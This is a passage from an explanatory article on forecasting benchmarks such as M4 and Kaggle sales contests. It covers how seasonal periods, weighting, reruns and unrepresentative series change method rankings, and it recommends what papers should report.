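The ranking of methods at each horizon can also depend on the forecasts they start from. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* compares methods for turning point forecasts into full distributions. When the point forecasts come from Theta, one method ranks best at all 12 horizons. When they come from exponential smoothing, one method is best at 1 period ahead, another at 3, a third at 6 and a fourth at 9 and 12.

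#### Seasonal periods, averages and reruns

Smaller changes can matter as much as the horizon. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say their seasonal periods follow M4, but they use 7 for daily data, where M4 used 1. On a random walk, the average change over seven days is about 2.6 times the average change over one day, so this choice alone would divide the MASE by about 2.6.

The wrong seasonal period can also make a benchmark too easy to beat. temporalcv's *Benchmark Results*, a page of test results for a software package, lists a seasonal naive forecast with a period of 12 at every M4 frequency, including yearly. Its average error is 47% higher than that of the plain naive forecast. The page has a warning about this, but a paper that copied the number as "seasonal naive" would make its own method look very good by comparison.

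Weighting the frequencies differently can change the M4 winner. The documentation of beam, a package for ranking methods, gives M4 results recalculated with equal weight for each of the six frequencies. Pawlikowski and colleagues come first, FFORMA second and Smyl third. Equal weights give the 359 weekly series as much influence as the 48,000 monthly ones. This is hard to justify for an overall measure, but it may suit a company whose data are mostly weekly, daily or hourly.

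Finally, a rerun may use different training data from the original method but keep its name. The original FFORMA entry learned its weights from all 100,000 M4 series. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* reruns it with different training data and labels the result "FFORMA_Original". The paper's own method would have placed first on M4's weekly series by sMAPE, with 6.42 against the original winner's 6.58, but only third by MASE.

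A researcher can reasonably change the rules to answer a new question. *ModelRadar*, for example, uses horizons that cover exactly one year. But the researcher then has to rerun every method under the new rules, because scores from older papers no longer apply.

### How far the series resemble real forecasting problems

Even a large, reliable difference in score on M4 shows only which method is better for series like those in M4. The organisers excluded series with missing values or intermittent demand, and generally required more than three full seasonal cycles of history. These rules make it easier to run every method on every series, but they leave out much of what businesses forecast.

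Spiliotis and colleagues, several of whom helped organise M4, examined whether competition data represent reality. They described each series by features such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, then reduced these features to two dimensions to plot each series as a point on a map. Two datasets that cover the same parts of the map contain similar kinds of series. But the researchers kept M4's seasonal period of 1 for weekly and daily data, so their method could not measure seasonality in those series.

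Bojer and Meldgaard used a similar map to compare M3 and M4 with six Kaggle contests, but set the seasonal period to 52 for weekly data and 7 for daily data. Companies ran most of the Kaggle contests to solve their own forecasting problems, so the series are realistic for at least those companies.

| Contest | Series | Frequency | Intermittent to some degree | Winner's error against the better naive forecast | Winning method |
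|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart sales, 2014 | 3,331 | Weekly | 16% | −27% | Statistical |
| Walmart in stormy weather, 2015 | 255 | Daily | Over 98% | −30% | Regression |
| Rossmann shops, 2015 | 1,115 | Daily | Over 98% | −74% | Boosted trees |
| Wikipedia page views, 2017 | About 145,000 | Daily | 26% | −27% | Neural networks |
| Favorita groceries, 2018 | About 210,000 | Daily | Over 98% | −60% | Boosted trees and neural networks |
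| Recruit restaurants, 2018 | 821 | Daily | Over 98% | −27% | Boosted trees and neural networks |

Boosted trees are sequences of decision trees. FFORMA uses them too, but in the Kaggle competitions they usually forecast the values directly. Most of the Kaggle series are less regular than M4's, with weaker trends and less connection between one value and the next. M3 and M4 cover much of the range of time series, but Bojer and Meldgaard conclude that adding more irregular and intermittent series would make them more representative.

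The figures for intermittency probably exaggerate the contrast. Bojer and Meldgaard filled gaps in the records with zeros, so sales at a shop that closes every Sunday could count as intermittent. Those sales are much easier to forecast than demand for a spare part that sells twice a year.

Kaggle entrants also had outside information, such as promotions, holidays and the weather, but its usefulness varied a good deal between contests. Promotions and holidays were essential in the Rossmann contest. In the stormy weather contest, the winner found that weather data helped little, even though entrants had the actual weather rather than a forecast. In the first Walmart contest, the top two entries ignored fuel prices, unemployment and the other economic variables.

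Makridakis and colleagues note that explanatory variables helped in the Tourism study only for forecasts one step ahead, but that variables a business knows in advance, such as its own promotions, generally do help. The M3 and M4 datasets contain no explanatory variables, so a comparison on them cannot show how well a method uses such information.

The ranking of methods also differs. In the Rossmann contest, the best entry that relied on conventional time series models came 26th, and even that one used boosted trees to correct its forecasts. The winner did 11% better. But simple methods sometimes came close to winning. In the first Walmart contest, the third-placed entry averaged the two nearest weeks of the previous year, lined up the holidays and adjusted for growth. Its error was 4% higher than the winner's.

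The Kaggle contests are no more representative of forecasting as a whole. Four of the six are about retail sales, and Bojer and Meldgaard accept that M4 covers a much wider range of business problems. The winners' large improvements over naive forecasts also cannot be compared with those in M4, because the Kaggle contests used different error measures and provided extra information.

#### The organisers' reply

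Petropoulos and Makridakis respond that "there will never be a 'perfect' forecasting competition". A fully representative competition would have to include all the real data that anyone needs to forecast and any useful background information, and entrants would have to forecast in real time. They compare competitions to laboratory experiments, because researchers can learn what affects accuracy from a competition that doesn't reproduce real-world conditions.

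Petropoulos and Makridakis announced that the next competition, M5, would include explanatory variables, and in 2020 it used 42,840 series of retail sales. This made it more realistic for retailers but narrower than M4. Makridakis and colleagues point out that its results, which come from ten American shops, may not apply to a grocer in China.

The reply is a fair defence of competitions, but someone using a ranking still has the same problem. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results, which model scored better depended on the kind of data. The pretrained model TimesFM-2.5 had a MASE 27% lower than Theta's on weekly Wikipedia page views, but on hourly electricity data Theta's was 13% lower than TimesFM-2.5's. Someone with electricity data would learn more from a small test on their own series than from either model's average over a large benchmark.

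### What a paper should report

A paper that uses M3, M4 or Tourism would be much easier to interpret if it included:

- the exact series, horizons, forecast origins and seasonal periods, and the formula for each average
- the scores of Theta and a naive forecast from the same code, checked against published values where the rules are the same
- sMAPE and MASE for each frequency, on the original test part, before any new kind of test
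- the size of the improvement over the best simple method, with a confidence interval that allows for related series, and the result from at least one other origin
- how the researchers chose the settings, how many versions they tried, and whether any model had trained on the series
- the forecasts themselves, so that others can score them in a different way
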